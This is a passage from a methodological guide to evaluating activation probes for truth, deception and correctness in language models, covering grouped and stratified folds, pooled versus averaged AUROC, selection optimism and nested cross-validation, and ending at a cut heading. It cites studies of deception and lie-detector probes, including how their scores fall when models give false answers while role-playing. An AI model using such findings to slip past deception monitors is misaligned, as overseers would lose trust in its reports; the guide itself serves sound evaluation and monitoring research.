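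A weaker form of the effect occurs in any group with equal numbers of both labels. For example, a dataset might contain ten statements about India, five true and five false. If a true statement is held out for testing, four true and five false ones remain, so a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be false. Holding out a false statement reverses the imbalance, so in either case most of the remaining statements have the opposite label to the test statement. For a balanced group of m texts, the two labels' shares of the remaining texts differ by 1/(m − 1), which is 1/9 for ten statements and 1 for a pair.

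This probably happened in a 2024 experiment with truth probes on Llama-2-13B. The researcher used 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, trained the probes on a random 80% of each set and tested them on the rest. Some accuracies were below 50%, although a probe that learns nothing should get about half right. The researcher concluded that dependence between the training and test data was enough to explain this. In a rerun with 10,000 randomly generated texts, no accuracy was far below 50%. The rerun also used different texts and labels, so it does not isolate the cause.

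The effect is easiest to see when the activations contain little information about the label, because the probe then has little to learn except the topic. If the probe detects truth, splitting pairs across folds can lower a good score somewhat, and the evaluator may never notice.

An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to check whether pairs have been divided between folds. Reversing the scores and reporting 0.7 instead of 0.3 would be a mistake, because the apparent signal comes from the split and would disappear on new statements. Keeping each pair in one fold removes the problem and automatically balances the classes.

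### Balancing the classes across folds

Stratified cross-validation gives each fold the same class proportions as the whole dataset, so every fold of the example benchmark has 20 positives. If the evaluator assigned texts to folds at random, the number of positives per fold would have a standard deviation of 3.3, and folds with 14 or 26 positives would not be unusual. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives the AUC a standard error of 0.068 on a fold with 14 positives and 0.053 on one with 26.

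With fewer positives, a random split may not give a usable result, because a fold with only one class has no positive-negative pairs and therefore no AUROC. If only 10 of the 300 texts were positive, about 46% of random five-fold splits would leave at least one fold without a positive.

Stratification also prevents a less obvious error, which is most extreme in leave-one-out cross-validation. There, each fold is a single text, so AUROC can't be computed within a fold and the evaluator has to pool the scores from all folds. For example, a detector might ignore the text and output the proportion of positives in its training data. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, it gives each positive a score of 9/19, because holding out a positive leaves 9 positives among the 19 training texts. It gives each negative a score of 10/19. Every negative scores higher than every positive, so the pooled AUROC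 is 0, although the correct value for a detector that ignores the text is 0.5.

The error can also make the score too high. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, describe an equally useless detector that outputs 1/p − 1/n, where p and n are the numbers of positives and negatives in the training data. Its output is higher when the test text is positive, so its pooled AUROC is 1.

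A logistic probe's intercept depends on the proportion of positives in its training set. If the activations are only weakly related to the label, this intercept can influence the pooled ranking more than the text does. In the stratified benchmark, all five training sets have 80 positives among 240 texts. A detector that outputs the training proportion therefore gives every text a score of 1/3, and its AUROC is 0.5, as it should be.

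When each group must stay within one fold, it may be impossible to balance the classes exactly across folds. A simple method starts with the groups that have the most uneven class counts and puts each one into the fold where it disturbs the balance least. Tong and colleagues used StratifiedGroupKFold, a standard software routine for this task.

Stratification balances only the properties the evaluator chooses. Folds with identical class proportions can still split a group of related examples between them, and one fold may have most of the long texts or most of the questions about medicine. Stratification also does not add positive examples or make the dataset more representative.

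### A small example with 20 positives in 120

Baygin and colleagues use a constructed example to show how much the score on a small test set depends on the split. The dataset has 120 observations, 20 of them positive, and the score is accuracy instead of AUROC. In one version, they hold out a random 15%, which is 18 observations with about three positives on average, and repeat this 20 times. In the other, they repeat stratified five-fold cross-validation 20 times.

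| | Mean accuracy | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 15% hold-outs | 87.8% | 77.8–94.4% | 5.3 points |
| Stratified five-fold runs | 88.3% | 85.8–90.8% | 1.2 points |

The means are nearly the same, but a researcher who ran only one hold-out could have reported an accuracy anywhere from 78% to 94%. Each misclassified observation lowers a hold-out's accuracy by 5.6 points. If the hold-out has three positives, each one missed lowers recall by 33 points. About 3% of hold-outs this size would contain no positives, so their AUROC would be undefined.

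The five-fold results vary less partly because of stratification and partly because each run tests all 120 observations, while each hold-out tests 18. Since every five-fold run tests the same 120 observations, the 1.2-point variation measures only how much the result depends on the division into folds. The usual standard error for an accuracy of 88.3% on 120 independent observations is 2.9 points, more than twice as large. Baygin and colleagues also warn that repeating the split does not enlarge the dataset.

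Accuracy is also a poor measure for this example, because a classifier that labeled everything negative would be right 83.3% of the time, only five points below the reported mean.

### Choosing the number of folds

With more folds, each detector trains on more data, but each fold contains fewer examples of the smaller class. For the example benchmark, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives the following errors at an AUROC of 0.85:

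| K | Training texts | Positives per fold | Largest change in a fold's AUROC from one positive | Standard error of one fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 240 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 270 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 285 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.120 |

The error of a single fold grows quickly with K, but the error of the mean hardly changes because there are more folds to average. If the folds were independent, the mean AUROC would have a standard error of 0.026 with 2, 5 or 10 folds and 0.027 with 20. The precision of the mean is therefore not a strong reason to choose one K over another.

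The size of the training set matters more. With two folds, each probe trains on 150 texts and may do clearly worse than the final probe, which trains on all 300. Going from 2 folds to 5 gives each probe 90 more training texts, while going from 5 to 10 adds only 30 and doubles the number of fits. Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 folds when the examples are independent. For the benchmark, 5 is enough, unless a test with half the training data shows that the probe is still improving quickly.

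K can't exceed the size of the smaller class, since every fold needs at least one example from it. In practice, K should be much lower. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' insider-trading follow-up has 24 honest responses, so ten folds would have two or three each, and a single honest response could change a fold's AUROC by up to 0.5.

When the data contain groups, the limit on the number of folds depends on how many groups include the smaller class. If all 100 positives in the benchmark came from four questions, five folds would be impossible because at least one would have no positives. An evaluator who counted only texts would expect 20 positives in each fold.

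### Checking and saving the assignment

Before training anything, the evaluator should check that no group appears in two folds and search for near-identical texts in different folds, since generated data often contain them under different identifiers. Every step that learns from the data, including scaling the activations, must use only the training folds.

A more thorough check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole evaluation, as Frank did and as Baygin and colleagues recommend for finding leaks. But shuffling individual labels can miss groups split across folds, because it also destroys the connection between a question and its labels.

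The evaluator can check whether the folds split groups by shuffling labels between whole groups. With 30 questions and ten answers to each, for example, the evaluator picks ten questions at random and labels their answers positive and the rest negative. These labels are meaningless, so the AUROC should be about 0.5 on average if each question stays in one fold. If questions are split across folds, a probe can use features of each question to predict its label and reach an AUROC near 1. For matched pairs, the evaluator can instead swap the two labels in a random half of the pairs. The AUROC then tends to fall below 0.5 if pairs are split across folds.

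The evaluator should save the assignment of texts to folds as well as the random seed, because the same seed can produce different folds if the software version or the order of the texts changes. Using one assignment for all detectors also makes their scores easier to compare. In Sharma and colleagues' main comparison, every method had the same training and test questions for each of five seeds.

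### Pooling the scores or averaging the folds

After five-fold cross-validation, each text has one score from a detector that did not train on it. The evaluator can compute an AUROC in each fold and average the five values, or pool all 300 scores and compute a single AUROC. The two methods can give very different results.

Take two folds, each with two positives and two negatives:

| | Positives | Negatives | AUROC |
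|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| Fold 2 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| Pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

Each detector ranks the texts in its own fold perfectly, so the average is 1. But the detector in fold 1 gives all its texts higher scores. When the scores are pooled, the positives from fold 2 rank below the negatives from fold 1, which makes 4 of the 16 pairs wrong.

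In the example benchmark, 16,000 of the 20,000 pooled pairs compare scores from two different probes. The probes differ in their weights and intercepts, so a score of 0.6 from one may correspond to 0.5 from another. In use, a single detector scores all texts, so such comparisons never occur. Averaging the AUROCs of the folds therefore gives a better estimate than pooling their scores.

Baygin and colleagues lean towards pooling, including for the ROC curve. Pooling lets readers recompute every result from one table of predictions, and the curves of separate folds are awkward to combine because their thresholds differ. It is convenient for counting correct and incorrect predictions when each detector's threshold comes from its own training data. For AUROC, this convenience doesn't make up for comparing pairs of examples scored by different detectors.

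Computing both is still useful. A large gap between them suggests that the probes' scores are on different scales, in which case a threshold chosen for one probe may not suit another. This includes the final probe, which is fitted separately and has its own scale.

Grouped folds often differ in size, so the evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose one fold has 30 positives, 40 negatives and an AUROC of 0.9, and another has 10 positives, 40 negatives and an AUROC of 0.7. The plain average, or macro-averaged AUROC over folds, is 0.80. Weighting by the number of positive-negative pairs gives 0.85, because the first fold has three times as many pairs. The plain average is simpler but gives a small, noisy fold the same influence as a large one. Either method can be reasonable, but the evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results.

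### Leave-pair-out cross-validation

Research on pooling and averaging goes back to medical and genetic studies with few patients. Montoya Perez and colleagues, who summarise this work, credit Parker and colleagues (2007) with finding that averaging removes the downward bias of pooling, and cite Forman and Scholz (2010) among several studies that found bias in cross-validated AUROCs. Airola and colleagues (2011) found that averaged scores vary a lot on small datasets, and proposed leave-pair-out cross-validation as an alternative.

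This method holds out one positive and one negative text, trains a detector on everything else, and checks which of the two scores higher. It repeats this for every possible pair, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the positive text scores higher. The same detector scores both texts in a pair, and the training set is only two texts smaller than the full dataset.

The drawback is the number of fits, which would be 20,000 for the example benchmark. At one second per fit, that is 5.6 hours for one layer and more than a week for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The method also doesn't give each text a single score, so it cannot produce an ROC curve. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this by holding out every pair, including pairs from the same class, and ranking each text by the number of pairs in which it scores higher. That would take 44,850 fits.

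Another method uses all pairs with less computation. Yousef (2019), in *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator*, divides the positives and the negatives into K folds each and holds out every combination of a positive fold and a negative fold, which takes K² fits. The usual method holds out each positive fold only with the negative fold of the same number. It takes K fits but has a higher variance because it compares fewer pairs.

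| Method on the example benchmark | Fits | Pairs compared | Pairs scored by two different detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds, averaged | 5 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Five folds, pooled | 5 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| All combinations of five positive and five negative folds | 25 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, pooled | 300 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Leave-pair-out | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

The extra pairs add little to the benchmark's precision. If we ignore the dependence between folds, the Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.0261 for the average over five folds and 0.0259 for all 20,000 pairs. With 15 positives and 15 negatives, the corresponding values are 0.079 and 0.072. Leave-pair-out is therefore most useful on small datasets, where it also needs few fits (225 in this case).

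Montoya Perez and colleagues tested the methods on simulated samples of 30 with 10 or 1,000 features. In the simulations without any signal, the true AUROC was 0.5. With ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, leave-pair-out estimates were almost unbiased. Pooled leave-one-out estimates were clearly too low with 10 features, but this bias disappeared with 1,000.

Activations have thousands of entries, so pooled leave-one-out may bias probe scores less than the small examples suggest. But the entries of real activations are correlated, unlike simulated noise, and reducing them to a few dimensions first may make the bias large again. Evaluators who average scores over stratified folds don't have to work out how large this bias is, and they need fewer fits.

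Leave-pair-out needs a further change when the data contain groups. If the two held-out texts answer different questions, the evaluator must also remove the other answers to both questions from the training set. The 25-fit method has a similar problem. When it holds out the positives of fold 1 and the negatives of fold 2, the negatives of fold 1 stay in training and may include correct answers to questions whose wrong answers are in the test set. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to remove all of both folds from the training set.

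Montoya Perez and colleagues drew samples of 30 points from prostate scans of 20 patients and compared each cross-validated AUROC with the detector's AUROC on the remaining points. Leave-pair-out was again almost unbiased by this standard. But the remaining points came from the same patients, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of the detectors would have done on a new patient.

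## Choosing the layer and settings without using the test data

After saving the folds of the example benchmark, the evaluator still has to choose a layer and several settings. The test texts must not influence any of these choices.

### What a detector study chooses or fits

| Choice | Usual basis | Uses labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Highest AUROC | Yes |
| Token pooling | Highest AUROC | Yes |
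| Regularisation (the penalty on large weights) | Highest AUROC | Yes |
| Scaling | Mean and standard deviation of each entry | No |
| Dimension reduction | Directions in which the activations vary most | No, unless AUROC decides how many to keep |
| Feature selection | Entries that differ most between the classes | Yes |
| Score direction | Which class scores higher | Yes |
| Stopping point of training | Highest AUROC on held-out examples | Yes |
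| Training seed | Arbitrary, or highest AUROC | Only in the second case |

When a step uses labels, fitting it on all the data can carry information about the test labels into the detector and produce a high score from pure noise. Scaling and dimension reduction can't reveal which test texts are positive, so fitting them on all the data usually causes less bias. But it still adapts the detector to the test texts, and anyone who uses the detector later will apply it to texts that had no part in the fitting.

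Fitting these steps inside the training fold takes almost no extra work. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests. In every split, Di Cicco fitted the scaling, the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and the logistic regression on the training part only.

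Score direction is easy to overlook. Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55, so an evaluator who always reports the higher value would report an average of about 0.53 for a useless detector on the example benchmark. The direction can also be unstable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested a probe built from the answers "yes" and "no" to one question about deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built the probe and reversed its direction because of their results. On false answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther, the probe had an AUROC of 0.196. Reversing it again would give 0.804, but the only reason to do so comes from the test labels. When true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the AUROC without this second reversal was 0.655.

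### A high score from pure noise

Gene expression researchers encountered this problem early because their datasets had thousands of features and few patients. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, describe earlier studies in which researchers selected genes on the whole dataset and cross-validated only the classifier. The estimated error was close to zero even when the classes did not differ. A classifier that makes no errors ranks every positive above every negative, so its AUROC is 1, but the correct value when the classes do not differ is 0.5.

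Suppose an evaluator makes the same mistake on the example benchmark, and all 4,096 entries are independent random noise. The evaluator uses all 300 texts to select the 20 entries whose class means differ most, then cross-validates a probe that uses the difference between the class means. By chance, each selected entry differs between the classes by about 0.38 standard deviations. The difference is also present in the test folds because their texts were used in the selection, so the expected AUROC is about 0.86, as high as that of the benchmark's real detector. If the evaluator repeats the selection within each training part instead, the expected AUROC is 0.5.

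Tuning settings on the test folds does less damage, but the effect is still large on small samples. Varma and Simon simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 features of pure noise. For one of their classifiers, a support vector machine, they selected features correctly inside each training part but chose two settings by the lowest cross-validated error. The cross-validated error of the chosen settings was below 30% on 38% of the datasets, although no classifier could do better than 50% error on new data.

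The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even when all the options are equally good. Recent studies cite Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) for this point.

### The size of selection optimism

Selection optimism is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores overstates the true performance of the option chosen. It has a simple formula when k options have the same true AUROC, A, and their measured scores have the same standard error s and the same correlation r with each other. The scores are correlated because all the options face the same test texts. Each score can be written as

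score = A + s × (√r × c + √(1 − r) × e)

Here c is a standard normal variable shared by all options, for example because the test set happens to be easy. Each option also has its own independent standard normal variable, e. The shared part raises or lowers all scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest, and it averages zero. The option with the highest score is the one with the largest e. The expected excess is therefore

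optimism = s × √(1 − r) × m

where m is the mean of the largest of k independent standard normal variables. It is 1.54 for 10 options and 2.07 for 32. With the example benchmark's standard error of 0.026, this gives:

| Options | r = 0.95 | r = 0.8 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| 32 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| 128 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.067 |

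Probes at different layers of one model tend to rank the texts similarly, so 0.95 is a reasonable guess for the correlation between them. At that correlation, choosing the best of 32 layers inflates the score by about 0.012. Ten different detectors probably agree less. If their correlation is 0.8, choosing the best one inflates the score by about 0.018, even though there are fewer to choose from.

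These correlations are assumptions, but an evaluator can estimate r by drawing bootstrap samples of the test texts, computing every layer's AUROC on each sample, and correlating the layers' scores across samples. The formula also assumes normal errors and equal correlations, but neighbouring layers are usually more alike than distant ones.

Because the formula is based on the assumption that all options are equally good, it gives an upper limit on the optimism for a given amount of noise. The error in the chosen option's score can't exceed the largest error among the options, and the two are equal on average only when the options are tied. If one layer is far better than the rest, it will be chosen despite the noise, and its score will have almost no optimism.

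### Best-layer scores in published studies

Aiersilan chose the best layer by its test AUROC, averaged over three seeds, on a test split of 80 texts. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best linear probe had an AUROC of 0.914. With 40 texts per class, the Hanley-McNeil standard error of that AUROC is 0.033. If all three seeds used the same test texts and the layers' scores had a correlation of 0.95, the optimism from choosing the layer on the test data would be at most about 0.016.

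An error of that size is too small to change the result of Aiersilan's main comparison, in which probes beat detectors based on repeated sampling by at least 0.367. But it matters for small differences, such as the 0.010 by which a small neural network beat the linear probe on the same questions with Qwen2.5-7B. The study also had a 10% validation split, which could have been used to choose the layer.

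*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data. The models process recordings of brain activity, but the probing method is the same. Over 36 combinations of dataset, model and initialisation, the change lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the output but was worse by more than 0.01 after the change. In 11, an intermediate layer kept its advantage. Optimism from choosing on test data explains only part of the average drop, because noise in the validation data can also lead to choosing a layer that really is worse.

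Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, separated real gains from selection optimism when choosing where to stop training. They studied detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules with an abnormal structure. Choosing the stopping point with the highest test AUROC raised the mean by 5.12 points out of 100 over using the end of training. On eight of the nine datasets, they also tried choosing the stopping point on one half of the test graphs and scoring it on the other half. The gain was 6.50 points when they chose and scored on the same half but only 2.86 when they used separate halves, so more than half of the apparent improvement was selection optimism.

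Which layer is best is often less certain than its score, so a single maximum is not enough to support a claim that a model represents deception "at layer 27". Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found AUROCs of at least 0.998 at the best layer of each of four Gemma 3 models. For the largest, which has 62 layers, the 95% bootstrap interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61. In Subhnil and colleagues' study of reasoning failures, AUROC peaked at only 0.73, at layer 23, and the interval for that peak overlapped those of most neighbouring layers.

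### 944 configurations on one test set

Choosing the layer and settings on the test set does much less harm when the test set is large. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a model's response is supported by the documents it was given. The probe reads the activations of a separate model that processes the documents, the question and the finished response. They used 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. They report scoring about 944 configurations on that one test split, and their headline AUROC of 0.924 is the best of eight pairings of a probe with another detector.

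Rathmayr and colleagues then measured how much part of this search inflated the AUROC. The headline detector takes a weighted average of the two detectors' scores, and they had 84 combinations of weight and probed model to choose from. They chose the best combination on a random half of the test responses, scored it on the other half, and repeated this with 400 random halves. On average, the winning combination's AUROC was only 0.002 too high.

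Sample size explains much of this. The published interval of 0.913 to 0.935 implies a standard error of about 0.006. This is less than a quarter of the example benchmark's, because the test set is nine times as large and the AUROC is higher. The options were also very similar, since changing the weight from 0.45 to 0.50 hardly alters the ranking. If all 84 options were equally good, the formula would give an optimism of 0.002 on halves of this size only if the correlation were about 0.99.

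The measured value covers 84 combinations, not all 944 configurations. But even if all 944 were equally good and had a correlation of only 0.95, the optimism on the full test split would be about 0.004. On the example benchmark, the same search would add 0.019 of optimism.

Even with a large test set, choosing settings on the test data inflates some measures more than others. F1, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.007 too high in the same check. Choosing the weight on the test data instead of using equal weights raised AUROC by 0.0004 but F1 by 0.016, because changing the weight shifts the scores relative to the fixed threshold.

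### Nested cross-validation step by step

Varma and Simon's remedy is to treat the choice of settings as part of training and repeat it for every test fold. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea back to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". In Varma and Simon's simulations, the error estimate from this nested procedure was very close to the error on independent data, with or without a real difference between the classes.

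Suppose the evaluator of the example benchmark wants to choose among 32 layers and four regularisation strengths, which makes 128 combinations:

1. Set aside fold 1, with its 60 texts, as the test fold.
2. For each combination, train a probe on three of the other four folds (180 texts) and compute its AUROC on the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has served as the validation fold, and average the four AUROCs.
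3. Take the combination with the highest average and train a new probe with it on all 240 texts.
4. Score fold 1 once with this probe.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with each of the other folds as the test fold, and average the five test AUROCs.

Scaling and any dimension reduction are part of every fit, so they use 180 texts in step 2 and 240 in step 3. If the data contain groups, each group must stay within a single inner fold, as in the outer folds.

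Each test fold needs 128 × 4 = 512 fits for the selection and one for the final probe, which makes 2,565 fits across the five test folds. At one second per fit, this takes 43 minutes, or 3.6 hours for five reruns. The language model runs only once, because the evaluator saves the activations of all layers. Reusing probes halves the 2,560 selection fits to 1,280, because a probe trained on folds 3, 4 and 5 can be validated on fold 2 when fold 1 is the test fold, and on fold 1 when fold 2 is the test fold.

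*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used these steps to choose among eight regularisation strengths. For a probe fitted to all of a task's data, the paper instead used ordinary cross-validation over all five folds. The paper notes that this choice is not nested, but it could not inflate the probe's score because that probe was tested only on other tasks.

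To build the detector for actual use, the evaluator of the example benchmark runs the same selection once more on all 300 texts. The nested AUROC estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than that of one particular layer. Different test folds may well lead to different layers. Di Cicco repeated nested selection over 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, with eight layers and five regularisation strengths. Layer 30 was selected 16 times, layer 29 was selected 13 times, and each of the other six was selected at least twice. The choice of layer made little difference, since the layers' average validation AUROCs were all between 0.873 and 0.878. The nested test AUROC was 0.881.

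Reporting an ordinary cross-validation result for the layer chosen most often would be a mistake. All 300 texts were used to choose that layer, so the result would again be too optimistic.

### Cheaper alternatives

Fixing the layer in advance avoids most of the computation. On the example benchmark, a fixed layer with four regularisation strengths needs 85 fits instead of 2,565. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) fixed the model, layer and pooling rules in *SkillEval* before validating probes that rate instruction documents for AI agents.

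A fixed layer may be a poor choice, but earlier results make a middle layer a sensible default. Aiersilan's best linear probes for Llama and Mistral were at blocks 13 to 18 of 32 on all three natural-language datasets. Rathmayr and colleagues also selected layers near the middle, using cross-validation on training data. Using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078, several times the optimism from choosing among 32 layers on the example benchmark.

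Leaving the regularisation strength at its default is riskier. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes on the full activations had test AUROCs of 0.786 to 0.851 with the default strength, and 0.886 to 0.900 after they tuned it on the training data. Reducing the activations to 512 principal components worked nearly as well without tuning, but they chose that number using the test set.

Another option is to choose the layer on a different dataset from the ones used for testing, which makes nested cross-validation unnecessary. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selected one of 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, keeping matched pairs in the same fold, and then tested five kinds of probe on other datasets. For the selection, it used a probe based on the difference between class means because that probe needs no iterative fitting.

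Choosing a layer on validation data works badly if the data are too easy. Von Klinski and colleagues' rule was to use the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. For two of the probes, this gave layers 4 and 5 of 80, possibly because many layers separated the simple training texts perfectly. They instead chose the layers for those two probes on a separate set of deceptive roleplays, which gave layers 22 and 36. This didn't use the final test labels, but they acknowledge that it gave the two probes an advantage over the others.

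Layers that score the same on easy data may differ on harder data. Kumar's probe at layer 27 of the largest Gemma model had a mean AUROC of 0.485 when the model answered in unusual styles, such as a pirate's. In a later experiment with layer 34, the mean was about 0.92. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, but something else probably changed too, because a smaller model's scores also rose, from 0.76 to 0.91, without any mention of a new layer.

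### Whether nesting is worthwhile on tiny samples

Nested cross-validation makes the final score vary more on small datasets, because the inner folds are small and the selection is therefore noisy. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes earlier research which found that ordinary cross-validation overstates accuracy more as the number of settings grows. Nesting removed this bias but increased the variance. The bias was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, and the example benchmark is in that range.

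The objection has some merit for a single dataset. An optimism of 0.012 is less than half the benchmark's standard error of 0.026, and combining the two gives a typical error of 0.029. If nesting raised the standard error above 0.029, the nested score would on average be further from the true value.

But averaging over ten independent datasets of this size reduces the standard error of the mean AUROC to 0.008, while the optimistic bias stays at 0.012. The bias also distorts comparisons by favouring whichever method had the most options to choose from. Repeating the nested procedure with new folds reduces the noise that comes from the split. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 repetitions as the accepted practice for cross-validation on small datasets with many features.

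*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes from weak evidence that tuning did not inflate its scores. It compared nested with ordinary cross-validation for probes that detect correct answers, and the ordinary score was 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for another. However, the ordinary version always used eight dimensions instead of the best of the ten dimension counts tested, so the comparison didn't measure the effect of picking the highest score. The standard deviation over folds was also 0.04 to 0.05, too large for five folds to reveal a bias of 0.01.

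With very few examples, it is better to compare fewer options than to select and test on the same data. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict chemical properties, notes that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. For a dataset like the insider-trading follow-up, which has 24 honest responses, this means fixing a middle layer and the pooling rule in advance and using the inner folds only to choose between two or three regularisation strengths.

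## What to vary when the evaluation is rerun

The evaluator of the example benchmark plans five runs of the procedure, each giving one AUROC. What the evaluator can learn from them depends on what changes between runs.

Suppose an evaluator fits the logistic probes five times, with five training seeds but the same folds, activations, layer and regularisation strength. The AUROC is 0.850 every time. The penalty on large weights gives the training loss a single minimum, and a standard solver starts from zero weights and makes no random choices, so the same 240 texts always produce the same probe.

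The standard deviation over the five runs is zero, but the AUROC still has a standard error of about 0.026, because a different set of 300 texts would have given a different score. Reporting "0.850 ± 0.000 over five seeds" would be accurate but would leave out this uncertainty. Some solvers go through the training texts in random order, but they approach the same minimum whatever the seed. If the AUROC changes with the seed, the solver has stopped too early and needs more iterations.

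### From data to score

Seven things can differ between two evaluations of the same kind of detector. Changing an early step usually means redoing the later ones, so variation in the data takes the most work to reveal. In this table, a forward pass is one pass of a text through the language model.

| What varies | What to repeat | Work on the example benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the dataset | Collect and label new texts | 300 texts, 300 labels, 300 forward passes, 5 fits |
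| Sampled model answers | Generate new answers to the same questions | 300 generations, 300 labels, 300 forward passes, 5 fits |
| Labels from a model judge | Label the same answers again | 300 judgements, 5 fits |
| Arithmetic in the language model | Recompute the activations on other hardware or with another batch size | 300 forward passes, 5 fits |
| Split | Draw new folds | 5 fits |
| Probe initialisation | Change the seed on the same folds | 5 fits |
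| Fitting library | Refit with another version or number of threads | 5 fits |

Five fits take about five seconds if the layer and settings are fixed, and nested selection among 128 combinations takes 43 minutes. Labeling the data usually costs far more than running either of these.

### Texts and exclusion rules

The Hanley-McNeil formula and the bootstrap are useful because few evaluators have the resources to collect a second benchmark. Both methods estimate from a single dataset how much the score would vary if new texts were collected under the same inclusion rules. Changing those rules can also change the score, and neither method accounts for that.

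In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematical problems and then judge their own solutions. A probe read the activations from the judging step to detect wrong answers. They excluded solutions that hit the length limit, which removed 534 of Llama-3.1-8B's 5,000 test answers on MATH, a set of competition problems. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of errors from 49% to 55%. Solutions that stop mid-sentence may also be easy to detect, so excluding them could affect the AUROC. An evaluator can check this by scoring the detector under both rules, without collecting new data.

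### Sampled answers

Many benchmarks contain answers that the language model generated itself. If it sampled them at random, generating them again would produce different answers and change some of the labels. For example, if a model had a one-in-three chance of getting each of 300 questions wrong, the number of wrong answers would have a standard deviation of about 8. Each new answer goes into the same fold as the old answer to that question.

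Greedy decoding can give different answers on different runs, even though it always picks the most probable next token. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, it reproduced an answer byte for byte only about 47% of the time. Rounding errors can differ between runs, for example when the model processes a text alongside different texts. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

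Regenerating an answer can change its wording without changing its label. Gulati and Wunder generated greedy answers from Llama-3.1-8B twice on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One set had 233 errors in 1,307 answers and the other had 229 in 1,308. The totals are close, but some questions may have switched from correct to incorrect and others from incorrect to correct. Gulati and Wunder do not report how much the probe's AUROC changes between generations, and they say that their uncertainty estimates omit repeated generation, among other things.

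Saving the answers lets other people reproduce the result, but the AUROC then describes performance on only one set of answers. To find out how much the AUROC changes with different answers, the evaluator has to generate and label a second set. This takes little effort if a program can check the answers, as in Gulati and Wunder's study, but a lot if people have to check them.

### Labels from a model judge

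Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained a detector with about 25 million parameters to score each claim in an answer. To label the claims, they sampled 20 more answers to the same prompt and had a language model judge whether each answer supported, contradicted or did not mention the claim. A claim's label is the share of contradictions among the answers that mentioned it. For AUROC, they counted a claim as positive if this share was at least 0.5.

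Sampling and judging both add noise to the labels. Suppose that 40% of all possible answers contradict a claim, so its label should be negative. If all 20 samples take a position, there is a 24% chance that ten or more contradict the claim and make the label positive. Most claims had labels near 0 or 1, where such a change is unlikely. Repeating the process takes a lot of work, because an answer with 15 claims needs 20 new samples and 300 judgements.

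Repeating the labelling would also only show whether the labels are stable, not whether they are correct. Zhang and colleagues checked correctness by having five people review 2,000 claims. The reviewers agreed with the automatic labels 89.4% of the time. Of the claims with high labels, 22.3% were factually correct, and these had received high labels mostly because the model's samples disagreed about them. If a model makes the same false claim in every sample, the claim gets a label of 0, and sampling again would not correct that label.

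Wrong labels change the AUROC itself, not just its precision. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores within each true class, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (1 − α − β)

Here A is the AUROC with correct labels, α is the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and β is the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. With A = 0.85 and both shares at 10%, the measured AUROC is 0.78. The drop of 0.07 is more than twice the benchmark's standard error and would appear in every rerun with the same labels. If the judge's mistakes instead depend on the same features the probe has learned, the measured AUROC can be too high. Having a person check a sample of the labels is therefore more useful than running the same judge twice.

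### Rounding and software

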